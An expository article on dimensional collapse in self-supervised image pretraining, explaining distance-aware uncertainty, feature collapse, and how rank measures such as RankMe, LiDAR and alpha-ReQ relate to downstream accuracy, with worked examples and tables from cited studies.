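# Dimensional collapse in self-supervised pretraining and what input information the features keep

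## Self-supervised features and the hope for distance-based uncertainty

Self-supervised pretraining trains a neural network on unlabelled data, using tasks made from the data itself. For example, the network may have to fill in a hidden part of an image or match two altered copies of the same photograph. The purpose is to get a network that computes vectors from its inputs that are useful for other work. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to pretrain on unlabelled data and then either continue training the whole network on whatever labels are available (fine-tuning) or train a small prediction head on top of it.

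The main reason to pretrain without labels is that labels are scarce. Another is that it might improve uncertainty estimates. A bird classifier given a photograph of a lorry will still return a species, often with high confidence. The lorry is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning it comes from a different distribution than the training data. If the network mapped lorries to vectors far from those of birds, a simple distance check would catch the mistake. Classifiers often fail to do this because training on labels does little to make them represent anything beyond what separates one species from another. Researchers hope that a network pretrained without labels will do better.

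### Encoders, projectors and views

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a method for training networks on images. SimCLR randomly crops each image, distorts its colours and blurs it, and repeats these random alterations, called augmentations, to get two different views of the same image. Chen and colleagues noticed that two crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, so without the colour distortion a network could match them by colour alone and learn little else.

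The encoder, the large network that people keep after pretraining, turns each view into a representation, which is a vector of 2,048 numbers in the standard SimCLR set-up. A much smaller network, the projector, turns the representation into an embedding of 128 numbers, and the loss is computed on that embedding. Chen and colleagues discard the projector after training. When they trained a simple classifier on each vector, the representation did more than 10% better than the embedding. Later tasks, including uncertainty estimation, therefore use the representation even though the loss is computed on the embedding, so a finding about embeddings may not hold for representations.

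### The training objectives

Contrastive objectives pull the embeddings of two views of one image together and push the embeddings of different images apart. A widely used one is the InfoNCE loss, which goes back to *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). Take a view with embedding $z$. Let $z^+$ be the embedding of the other view of the same image (the positive), and let $z^-_1, \ldots, z^-_K$ be embeddings of views of other images (the negatives). In the form now common, the loss for this view is

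$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^-_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, and the temperature $\tau > 0$ is a constant that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability of picking the positive out of $K+1$ candidates, if the choice depends on similarity to $z$.

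SimCLR takes its negatives from the rest of the batch, so each view has 8,190 negatives at the default batch size of 4,096 images. A network that mapped every image to the same vector could not distinguish the positive from the negatives, and its loss would be ln 8,191, or about 9.0. At a temperature of 0.1, a view whose vector coincides with its positive and is orthogonal to all its negatives has a loss of about 0.3.

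Non-contrastive objectives have no negatives, so they need another way to prevent complete collapse, in which every input gets the same vector. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) describes the main methods. BYOL trains one network to predict a second network's output for the other view, and the second network's weights are a slow moving average of the first's. SimSiam omits the moving average and blocks the gradient on one side. VICReg adds loss terms that maintain the variance of each dimension and discourage different dimensions from carrying the same information. Preventing complete collapse does not rule out dimensional collapse, in which the vectors differ but vary only within a smaller subspace. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can happen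 even in contrastive training.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) hides parts of the input and predicts their representations from the visible parts. I-JEPA is a version for images. Masking produces the views, so nobody has to choose which recolourings and blurs to apply.

Contrastive, non-contrastive and JEPA methods all compare vectors with vectors and are commonly called joint-embedding objectives. Reconstruction objectives compare the network's output with the input. *Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning* (2023) describes the architectural difference: an autoencoder has a decoder, which turns the representation back into an input, where contrastive methods have a projector. The masked autoencoder (MAE) hides patches of an image and predicts their pixel values. For later tasks, users remove the decoder and keep the encoder.

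### Distance awareness

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin et al., 2020) formalizes the idea that uncertainty should grow with distance from the training data. Its example is a chatbot that answers questions about the weather and has to detect when a user asks about something else.

Liu and colleagues start from a worst case in which the true labels outside the training domain could be anything. Under the Brier score, a standard measure of predictive error, the best policy in this case is to trust the model inside the domain and give every label equal probability outside it. Following that policy requires an estimate of whether an input lies inside the domain, and they infer that the model therefore needs a good measure of distance from the training data. Their derivation establishes the policy, but the step from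 domain membership to distance is an extra assumption, though a reasonable one where unfamiliar inputs lie apart from familiar ones.

A model is then *input distance aware* if some summary $u(x)$ of its predictions, such as their entropy or variance, satisfies

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{IND}})\big), \qquad d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{IND}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{IND}}} \|x - x'\|_X^2$$

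where $v$ is a monotonic function and $\mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{IND}}$ is the training domain. The subscript $X$ on the norm carries much of the weight. It stands for a *meaningful* distance, such as how far two sentences differ in meaning, and not for a count of differing pixels or letters.

If the definition is taken literally with Euclidean distance, a point in the empty gap between two clusters counts as close to the training data, because the average squared distance to the data equals the squared distance to their mean plus a constant. Working methods use more local measures. For example, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) uses the distance to the nearest class centroid. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), as *probly* (2026) describes it, fits a Gaussian to each class of feature vectors and treats low density as a sign of uncertainty.

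A standard classifier is not distance aware. Its score for class $k$ is the inner product of the feature vector $h(x)$ and a weight vector for that class, so confidence depends on how far $x$ lies from the decision boundary. An input far from the boundary gets high confidence even if no training data lie nearby. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), an extended account of the same method, treats distance from the boundary and distance from the training data as equally important parts of uncertainty.

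Liu and colleagues' remedy has two halves. One is an output layer whose uncertainty grows with distance in feature space; they use a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance rises as an input moves away from the training points. The other half falls to the encoder, which has to preserve distance. For any two inputs,

$$L_1 \|x_1 - x_2\|_X \;\le\; \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_H \;\le\; L_2 \|x_1 - x_2\|_X, \qquad 0 < L_1 < 1 < L_2$$

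Mathematicians call such a map bi-Lipschitz. The upper bound stops meaningless changes to the input from causing large jumps in the features, while the lower bound stops meaningful changes from disappearing. Together they guarantee that if one pair of inputs is more than $L_2/L_1$ times as far apart as another pair, it is also farther apart in feature space. When $L_1$ is close to zero, the map is still bi-Lipschitz, but this guarantee is nearly useless.

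### Why classifiers break the lower bound

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced DUQ and gave the name *feature collapse* to the case where a network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones. In its toy example, the input features $x_1$ and $x_2$ both have mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is the sign of $x_1$, apart from occasional random flips. The best classifier uses only the sign of $x_1$, so it treats the input (1, 1000) like any other input with $x_1 = 1$, even though (1, 1000) is very far from anything in the training data.

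Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that whether ignoring $x_2$ is a mistake depends on what it measures. If the two numbers are medical measurements, a doctor would want to know about a value of 1000. If $x_2$ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, ignoring it is correct. We cannot tell from the labels alone which case applies, so the judgement has to come from the choice of what counts as a meaningful distance.

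Suppose a bird photograph is described by three independent numbers, each with mean zero: species (variance 1), background (variance 4) and colour tint (variance 2). Let the meaningful distance between two photographs be the Euclidean distance between their triples. A species classifier needs only the first number, so suppose its encoder keeps only that one. Two photographs that differ only in background are then at distance zero in feature space, so no positive $L_1$ satisfies the lower bound.

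Suppose an unfamiliar photograph has average species and tint but a background value of 10, five standard deviations from the mean. By Liu and colleagues' definition, its distance from the training data is 10² + 7 = 107, compared with 14 for a typical training photograph. In the classifier's features, the corresponding distances are 1 and 2, so the unfamiliar photograph appears closer to the training data than a typical training photograph does.

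The loss in this example only permits the encoder to drop the background, but some losses reward collapse. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied deep kernel learning, which trains an encoder together with a Gaussian process on its features. Near the end of training, the part of the loss that measures fit to the data becomes constant, so training essentially minimizes the log-determinant of the matrix of similarities between training inputs. That determinant shrinks as the inputs' feature vectors move closer together. Training therefore pushes feature distances towards zero, even though the Gaussian process, which should be the ideal distance-aware output layer, depends on them.

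They tested two such models, both trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used images of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. Without a bi-Lipschitz constraint, one model scored 0.498 and the other 0.876. With the constraint, both scored about 0.96. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 93% and 96% in every case, so a model can classify well and still fail to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint, because the constrained models also used a different network architecture.

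The constraint in that experiment combines spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances, with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the added part stretches distances by a factor of at most $c < 1$, the whole layer multiplies them by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$, so no nonzero distance can shrink to zero. But for the network's inputs, these are distances in pixel space. Liu and colleagues say that bi-Lipschitz networks usually preserve meaningful distance instead, and support this with an argument about robustness to small perturbations, not a proof.

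DUQ penalizes the network's gradient, an approach with no firmer basis. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) found that the penalty had to raise small gradients as well as lower large ones, since even a constant function is perfectly smooth. They call their explanation of why this works speculative, because mathematically the features could still collapse in directions the penalty does not affect. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, add that neither kind of constraint explicitly preserves the information specific to each input.

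### The argument for pretraining without labels

If labels cause the trouble, training without them might avoid it. *CADet* (2022), which describes a detector for unfamiliar and adversarially altered images, attributes the detector's strong results on altered images to the "inherent label-agnostic nature" of contrastive learning. That explanation is an interpretation, and the detector also did very well on one benchmark when it ran on a supervised network.

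Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. A label-free objective does not reward the encoder for dropping information that is irrelevant to the label.
2. So the features keep that information.
3. What the features keep shows up in the distances between them.
4. So unfamiliar inputs land far from the training data.

For the bird photographs, this means the encoder must retain background and tint as well as species, at a scale large enough to affect distances, so that the photograph with background 10 lies far from the others. The encoder's weights must also stay frozen after pretraining. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a pretrained network on labelled data from a single domain, such as one kind of medical image, brings the collapse back. Adding a contrastive loss during fine-tuning could in theory preserve the features that would otherwise be lost, but the paper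 argues that the supervised loss usually dominates when the two conflict.

Even with the encoder frozen, none of the four steps is guaranteed. SimCLR's loss doesn't use species labels, but it rewards embeddings that stay the same when colours, including tint, change. The first step therefore depends on the augmentations as well as on the absence of labels. The second step doesn't follow because a loss that doesn't reward dropping information may not reward keeping it either. An encoder with limited capacity, or one whose vectors vary in only a few directions, may lose information about the background even if the loss doesn't reward losing it.

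The third step confuses keeping information in the features with keeping its effect on distance. Suppose an encoder outputs species, one hundredth of background, and tint. Multiplying the second output by 100 recovers the background exactly. But a background value of 10 now moves the photograph by only 0.1 in feature space, which is small compared with the ordinary variation in species and tint.

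An unfamiliar input may differ from the training data in a property that never varied during pretraining. If every pretraining photograph came from an ordinary camera, no objective on those photographs, with or without labels, would have directly trained the encoder to distinguish infrared photographs from ordinary ones.

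## What dimensional collapse is, and what it is not

A vector of 2,048 numbers can vary in far fewer than 2,048 independent ways. If the second number always equals the first, for example, it adds no information. In dimensional collapse, much of the vector is redundant, and nearly all the variation is confined to a smaller subspace.

### The definition

Suppose a network computes vectors $z_1, \ldots, z_N$ for $N$ inputs, each with $D$ numbers, and let $\bar z$ be their mean. Their covariance matrix is

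$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \bar z)(z_i - \bar z)^\top$$

The eigenvectors of $C$ are $D$ perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the vectors along its direction. (The singular values of a covariance matrix equal its eigenvalues, so papers use both terms.) An eigenvalue of zero means the vectors do not vary in that direction.

Measured variances are almost never exactly zero, so the definition needs a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and call it dimensional collapse when, for some $r$ smaller than both $N$ and $D$,

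$$\lambda_i \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for } i = r+1, \ldots, D$$

Whether an encoder counts as collapsed depends on the tolerance $\varepsilon$. The encoder from the bird example that outputs species, one hundredth of background, and tint has eigenvalues 2, 1 and 0.0004, so it has collapsed if the tolerance is 0.001 but not if it is 0.0001. Multiplying every vector by 10 would multiply the eigenvalues by 100, and the encoder would no longer count as collapsed at 0.001, although the shape of the data would be the same. It therefore makes sense to set the tolerance as a fraction of the largest eigenvalue. The sample size also matters, because $N$ vectors can vary in at most $N-1$ directions around their mean. For example, 500 images cannot fill 2,048 dimensions, whatever the encoder.

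Checking the variance of each coordinate separately can miss dimensional collapse. If two coordinates each have variance 1 but their correlation is 0.99, their covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01. Balestriero and colleagues therefore describe dimensional collapse as redundancy between dimensions.

### First observations

Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) first described dimensional collapse in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 to give two views of an image the same embedding, without negatives or any of the usual safeguards against complete collapse. Their projector had only two outputs, so they could plot the embeddings directly, and every embedding landed on a single point.

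They then added batch normalisation after the projector, which rescales each coordinate to variance 1 within a batch. The embeddings could no longer collapse to a single point, but they now fell on a line. In a third version they whitened the embeddings, which also removes the correlations between coordinates, and the embeddings spread over the plane.

The same patterns appeared when the embeddings had 128 numbers. Accuracy here is that of a linear classifier on the representation, and the correlation is the average absolute correlation between two embedding coordinates:

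| Last step of the projector | Average standard deviation | Correlation | Final training loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 35.44% |
| Batch normalisation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7.01 | 70.85% |
| Whitening | 1.00 | 0.00 | 39.04 | 84.41% |

If every pair of coordinates had a correlation of exactly 0.99, a single direction would hold 99% of the variance and the other 127 together would hold the remaining 1%. Monitoring the training loss would not detect such a collapse, since the loss was lower for the collapsed embeddings than for the whitened ones.

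Negatives push the embeddings of different images apart, but they can still leave some dimensions unused. Jing and colleagues found this with SimCLR, which they trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs with a two-layer projector. They computed the 128-dimensional embeddings of the validation images and plotted the singular values of the covariance matrix in sorted order on a logarithmic scale. A number of the singular values dropped to zero.

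### Embeddings and representations

Both groups found this collapse in embeddings, but later tasks use representations, and the two need not collapse together. For example, a projector that is a single matrix mapping 2,048 numbers to 128 must send at least 1,920 independent directions of the representation space to zero. The representations can vary along these directions without changing the embeddings. With any linear projector, the rank of the embeddings cannot exceed that of the representations, but it can be much lower.

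Jing and colleagues also plotted the spectrum of SimCLR's 2,048-dimensional representations. The representations collapsed when the network was trained without a projector, but not with one. Manna and colleagues report a similar pattern on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With a projector, the embeddings still had some negligible eigenvalues, but the eigenvalues of the representations showed no sharp drop.

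Balestriero and colleagues go further and write that no such collapse occurs before the projector. This is true if collapse means a sharp drop in the spectrum, but representations can still use their dimensions unevenly. *LDReg* (Huang, Campello and colleagues, 2024) measured the effective rank of SimCLR's representations, a smooth count of the directions in which they vary appreciably, at about 470 out of 2,048.

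### Other kinds of collapse

In complete collapse, every eigenvalue is zero because all the vectors are the same. Sansone, Lebailly and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Collapse-Proof Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, call this representation collapse and distinguish it from dimensional collapse, cluster collapse and intracluster collapse. Some methods assign each input to a prototype, which is a reference vector for a group of similar inputs. In cluster collapse, the network uses only some of the prototypes. In intracluster collapse, the vectors within a cluster are nearly identical. Sansone and colleagues compare this to neural collapse in supervised classifiers, where all training images of a class end up at almost the same point.

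Neural collapse can cause dimensional collapse. If ten classes shrink to ten points, the vectors vary in at most nine directions, even in a space of 512 dimensions. But clusters can collapse without any loss of rank. If a quarter of the images map to each of the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the covariance matrix is the identity, which has the best possible spectrum, yet images in the same cluster have identical vectors. Conversely, vectors along a line have collapsed dimensionally even if no two of them coincide.

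Sansone and colleagues prove that their method, CPLearn, can produce embeddings that are both clustered and uncorrelated. CPLearn ties each embedding to one of a fixed set of code vectors. To prevent intracluster collapse, they use many more codes than the embedding has dimensions, so that each cluster holds fewer images.

Feature collapse, which van Amersfoort and colleagues identified in classifiers, occurs when particular inputs that should be apart get nearly the same features. It does not depend on the overall spread of the vectors. A covariance matrix computed on bird photographs describes only how the features of birds vary, so it can have full rank even if the features of a lorry fall among them. Dimensional collapse leads to feature collapse only if the missing directions would have separated inputs that should be apart.

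### Does low rank mean lost information?

Suppose an encoder copies the three numbers that describe a bird photograph into the first three of 2,048 coordinates and fills the rest with zeros. The covariance matrix has 2,045 eigenvalues of zero, which is a severe dimensional collapse by the definition above. But the three numbers are still in the vector, so the encoder has lost nothing. The number of nonzero eigenvalues should therefore be compared with the number of ways in which the inputs vary, rather than with the width of the vector.

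A nonlinear code can pack information even more tightly. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324, from which both numbers can be recovered. A continuous encoder that maps a two-dimensional region of inputs to one number must give some different inputs the same value, but it can still give each image in a finite set a different value.

#### Full rank from a single number

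The reverse case is a curve that winds through every dimension, such as the helix in three-dimensional space that *IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) uses as an example. Points along the helix vary in all three directions, so their covariance matrix has full rank, but a single number, the position along the curve, determines each point. The intrinsic dimension, which is the number of free parameters needed to describe the data, is therefore 1.

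The mismatch can be much larger. Suppose an encoder converts a bird photograph's tint into an angle $t$, spread evenly over the circle, and outputs

$$(\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \ldots, \cos 64t, \sin 64t)$$

These 128 coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance ½, so their spectrum is flat. The encoder is ideal by any measure of rank, but it has discarded both species and background.

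Measuring intrinsic dimension requires the distances between points. Mordacq and colleagues connect the points by the shortest possible tree and track how its total length grows with the number of points $n$. For data of intrinsic dimension $d$, the length grows like $n^{(d-1)/d}$, so it levels off for a curve and grows like $\sqrt{n}$ for a surface. This method gives the correct dimension of 1 for the helix. A common alternative, TwoNN, uses the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. On an evenly spaced helix, these distances are equal for nearly every point, so TwoNN's estimate goes to infinity as the sample grows.

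Trained encoders show a milder version of the same mismatch. Huang and colleagues estimated the local dimension around each representation from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by $2^m$, the local dimension is $m$. They compared methods on two types of network, ResNet-50 and ViT-B, whose representations have 2,048 and 768 numbers respectively:

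| Network | Method | Effective rank | Average local dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 470.2 | 18.8 |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 583.8 | 15.9 |
| ViT-B | SimCLR | 283.7 | 13.3 |
| ViT-B | MAE | 86.4 | 25.8 |

On both networks, the method with the higher effective rank has the lower local dimension. Huang and colleagues conclude that BYOL's representations spread widely overall but collapse locally. Mordacq and colleagues suggest that a large gap between effective rank and intrinsic dimension may mean that the data lie on a curved surface. Neither number measures how much information the encoder has lost, because the images themselves may have only a few degrees of freedom in any small neighbourhood.

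It is also unclear whether a low intrinsic dimension is a fault. Across 33 pretrained models, Mordacq and colleagues found that models with lower intrinsic dimension tended to classify better, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. But Huang and colleagues raised BYOL's accuracy from 67.6% to 68.5% by training it to have a higher local dimension. These results are compatible because the first compares different models and the second changes how one method is trained. *Using Representation Expressiveness and Learnability to Evaluate Self-Supervised Learning Methods* (2022) hypothesizes that features learned without labels need some complexity to hold enough information about the dataset. All this evidence concerns classification accuracy, and a model can classify birds accurately without keeping information about the background.

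#### Full rank without the property that matters

An encoder's features can also have the same rank as its data while omitting the one property that makes an input unfamiliar. Suppose the species number $s$ is normally distributed and the encoder outputs $s$, tint, and $s^2 - 1$. These three features are uncorrelated and have variances 1, 2 and 2, so their rank is 3. The original triple also has rank 3, so comparing ranks shows no loss, even though the encoder has replaced the background with a second function of species.

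The unfamiliar photograph from before, with average species and tint and a background value of 10, has features (0, 0, −1). By Liu and colleagues' definition, its distance from the training data in feature space is 6, compared with 10 for a typical training photograph, even though the encoder has full rank.

#### Whitening after training

Whitening can raise the effective rank of a trained encoder's features without adding any information. It rotates the feature vectors into the eigenbasis of their covariance matrix, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and may then rotate them back. Every step is reversible, so the whitened features contain the same information as the originals.

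For the encoder that shrinks background to one hundredth, whitening turns the eigenvalues 2, 1 and 0.0004 into three ones. A background value of 10, which used to move the photograph's features by 0.1, now moves them by 5. But if the encoder had dropped the background and its third output held only a little numerical noise, whitening would scale that noise up to variance 1 and produce the same three eigenvalues. If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, no linear transformation can whiten the features, as Hua and colleagues point out. In their own experiment, they whitened embeddings during training, which, unlike whitening a trained encoder's features, changes what the encoder learns.

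#### The linear case

Low rank is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the loss of input information. There is a firmer connection if the encoder is linear. Suppose $z = Wx$, where $W$ is a matrix, and let $C_x$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs. Then

$$C_z = W C_x W^\top, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(C_z) \le \mathrm{rank}(C_x)$$

If $C_z$ has lower rank than the input covariance, $W$ sends to zero some direction in which the inputs vary. Two inputs that differ only along that direction get the same vector, so the encoder has lost the information that distinguishes them. If the ranks are equal, $W$ is one-to-one on the subspace in which the data lie, and the inputs can be recovered. This argument uses exact rank, so a tiny but nonzero eigenvalue still preserves the information in principle, though noise or rounding may make it unrecoverable in practice.

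Even for a linear encoder, features with the same rank as the data may not keep properties that never varied in the data. For example, if no pretraining photograph was infrared, an encoder that copies species, background and tint but ignores the type of camera still produces features with the same rank as the data.

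## Measuring rank, and what the number predicts

The spectrum of 2,048-dimensional representations is a list of 2,048 numbers. To compare encoders, researchers usually reduce this list to a single measure of rank. The common measures weight weak directions so differently that one encoder can look fully spread out by one measure and nearly collapsed by another.

### Counting directions

Let $Z$ be the $N \times K$ matrix whose rows are the vectors, and let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \ldots$ be its singular values. If the vectors have mean zero, the square of each singular value is $N$ times an eigenvalue of their covariance matrix, and that eigenvalue is the variance of the vectors along one direction. Each singular value is therefore proportional to the standard deviation along that direction.

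The exact rank of $Z$ is the number of nonzero singular values. In practice it needs a threshold, much like the tolerance in the definition of dimensional collapse. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *RankMe*, give a typical rule, which counts $\sigma_k$ if

$$\sigma_k > \sigma_1 \cdot \max(N, K) \cdot \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is about $10^{-7}$ for 32-bit numbers. With 25,600 vectors, the threshold is about 0.26% of the largest singular value. A direction just above it counts as much as the strongest direction, and one just below it does not count at all.

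Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, needs no threshold. It divides each singular value by their sum, so that the results add up to 1, and takes the exponential of their Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

$$\mathrm{erank}(Z) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Garrido and colleagues apply this formula to the embeddings of a pretrained network and call the result RankMe. The participation ratio uses squared singular values instead:

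$$\mathrm{PR}(Z) = \frac{\big(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\big)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^4}$$

If $m$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, both formulas give $m$. Multiplying every vector by 10 changes neither result.

The measures differ when the singular values are unequal. The table compares two spectra with four singular values each and includes the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance of the strongest direction. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, point out that for vectors with mean zero, the stable rank equals NE-Sum, another published measure.

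| Measure | (4, 3, 2, 1) | (9.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 4 | 4 |
| Singular values above 2% of the largest | 4 | 1 |
| Effective rank | 3.60 | 1.18 |
| Effective rank of the squared values | 2.94 | 1.00 |
| Participation ratio | 2.54 | 1.00 |
| Stable rank | 1.88 | 1.00 |

For the first spectrum, most of the gap between 3.60 and 2.54 comes from squaring. The largest singular value is 40% of the sum, but its square is 53% of the sum of squares, so the squared spectrum is less even. Squaring alone lowers the effective rank to 2.94. The remaining drop to 2.54 occurs because the participation ratio gives less weight to small values than entropy does.

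In the second spectrum, the three weak directions make up 3% of the sum of the singular values but only 0.03% of the variance. They still raise the effective rank slightly, while the participation ratio is 1.00 to two decimal places. The average squared distance between two vectors is twice their total variance, so the weak directions contribute only 0.03% of that distance. The participation ratio reflects this better than RankMe does.

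RankMe also does not subtract the mean from the vectors. Suppose the vectors vary equally in three directions around a mean that lies far from the origin in a fourth direction. Their singular values could be (9.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), where 9.7 comes entirely from the mean. RankMe would be 1.18, but after subtracting the mean, the effective rank would be 3.00. RankMe can therefore rise during training because the mean has shrunk, even if the variation around it does not change.

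### The decay exponent

α-ReQ measures how quickly the spectrum falls off. It assumes that the $i$-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ and estimates $\alpha$ by fitting a straight line to the eigenvalues on a log-log plot. A flat spectrum has $\alpha = 0$, and a steeper one has a larger $\alpha$. The preferred value is 1. Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, reported that networks with $\alpha$ closer to 1 did better on later tasks, across several architectures and pretraining objectives.

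The estimate depends heavily on which eigenvalues are included in the fit. The singular values (4, 3, 2, 1) correspond to eigenvalues in the ratio 16 : 9 : 4 : 1. Fitting the first two gives $\alpha \approx 0.83$, close to the supposed ideal, while fitting the last two gives $\alpha \approx 4.8$. Tsitsulin and colleagues note in *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (2023) that statisticians consider this way of fitting a power law inaccurate.

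Arputharaj and colleagues fit the line from the 10th eigenvalue up to 90% of the dimension. This leaves out the nine strongest directions, so an encoder with 99% of its variance in those nine could get the same $\alpha$ as one with a far more even spectrum. In their tests, $\alpha$ did not correlate significantly with accuracy on most datasets. Among models with $\alpha$ below 1, where moving towards 1 should help, those with a higher $\alpha$ tended to have lower accuracy on three datasets.

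### LiDAR

A direction can have high variance for reasons unrelated to the image's content. In *LiDAR*, Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out that a linear layer can give the covariance matrix almost any spectrum, and that even a random mapping can have a high effective rank. Their measure separates differences between images from differences between views of the same image.

For an image $x$, let $\mu_x$ be the average embedding of its views, and let $\mu$ be the average of $\mu_x$ over all images. LiDAR computes a between-image covariance $\Sigma_b$ from the differences $\mu_x - \mu$, and a within-image covariance $\Sigma_w$ from the differences between each view's embedding and $\mu_x$. It then takes the effective rank of

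$$\Sigma_{\mathrm{lidar}} = \Sigma_w^{-1/2}\, \Sigma_b\, \Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

using the eigenvalues in place of singular values. A small constant added to the diagonal of $\Sigma_w$ makes the inversion possible. The measure comes from linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating labelled classes, with each image treated as a class of its own.

Suppose an encoder has three independent outputs. Two of them have variance 1 between photographs and variance 0.1 between views of the same photograph. The third depends only on where the random crop falls, so it has variance 1 between views and the same average for every photograph. Over all views, the three variances are 1.1, 1.1 and 1, and the effective rank is 3.00 to two decimal places. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma_{\mathrm{lidar}}$ are 10, 10 and 0, so LiDAR is 2.

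LiDAR needs the augmentations used in pretraining, which are not always available for a downloaded model. It also needs many views. Thilak and colleagues used 1,000 images with 50 views each for I-JEPA and 10,000 images with 10 views each for VICReg.

### RankMe's evidence

Garrido and colleagues tested whether effective rank could replace labels in choosing between pretrained networks. They trained 110 models on ImageNet with five joint-embedding methods: SimCLR, VICReg, two variants of VICReg, and DINO, which is based on clustering. All the models used a ResNet-50 encoder and trained for 100 epochs. Within each method, they varied settings such as learning rate, weight decay, softmax temperature and the weights of the loss terms. They computed RankMe from the embeddings of 25,600 images and compared it with the accuracy of linear classifiers on 11 datasets.

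The theoretical argument starts from the fact that a linear classifier multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a constant, so the rank of its output can exceed the rank of its input by at most 1. If the table of correct answers has a higher rank than that, the classifier cannot reproduce it exactly. The maximum training accuracy therefore increases with the rank of the input until that rank exceeds the number of classes.

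This argument covers training accuracy on the embeddings, but users care about test accuracy on the representations, often on other datasets. Garrido and colleagues found that, across their models, training accuracy rose with test accuracy, and accuracy on embeddings rose almost monotonically with accuracy on representations. Rank on ImageNet also correlated with rank on other datasets, with a coefficient above 0.99.

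Among models trained with the same method, those with higher rank generally classified better, most clearly for DINO. Choosing each setting by the highest rank instead of by ImageNet labels lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. α-ReQ was less dependable. In one comparison of VICReg learning rates, selecting by it gave a model with 36.2% accuracy on the embeddings, when the best model had 59.7%.

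In Garrido and colleagues' experiments, high rank was necessary for good accuracy but not sufficient. The most accurate VICReg model on a dataset of car photographs, for example, did not have the highest rank. They also say that RankMe should be used only to compare runs of the same method, because methods differ in other ways that affect accuracy.

### Where the link holds and where it fails

Thilak and colleagues extended that study's comparison of five methods, none of them JEPAs, to I-JEPA and data2vec, which also predicts representations of masked input. For each method, they trained models with different settings and used Kendall's τ to measure how well RankMe and LiDAR ranked the models by accuracy. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that a measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

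| Method | τ for RankMe | τ for LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| VICReg | 0.21 | 0.81 |

The VICReg result is surprising because Garrido and colleagues had found RankMe useful for that method. RankMe's correlation with accuracy was higher early in training and fell later. LiDAR correlated well with accuracy when computed on VICReg representations, but the correlation could be negative when it was computed on high-dimensional VICReg embeddings.

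A high correlation does not guarantee a good choice of model, either. When Thilak and colleagues drew 20 sets of I-JEPA settings at random, RankMe put most pairs of models in the right order (τ = 0.83). Yet the model with the highest RankMe had an accuracy of 53.4%, compared with 69.0% for the best model.

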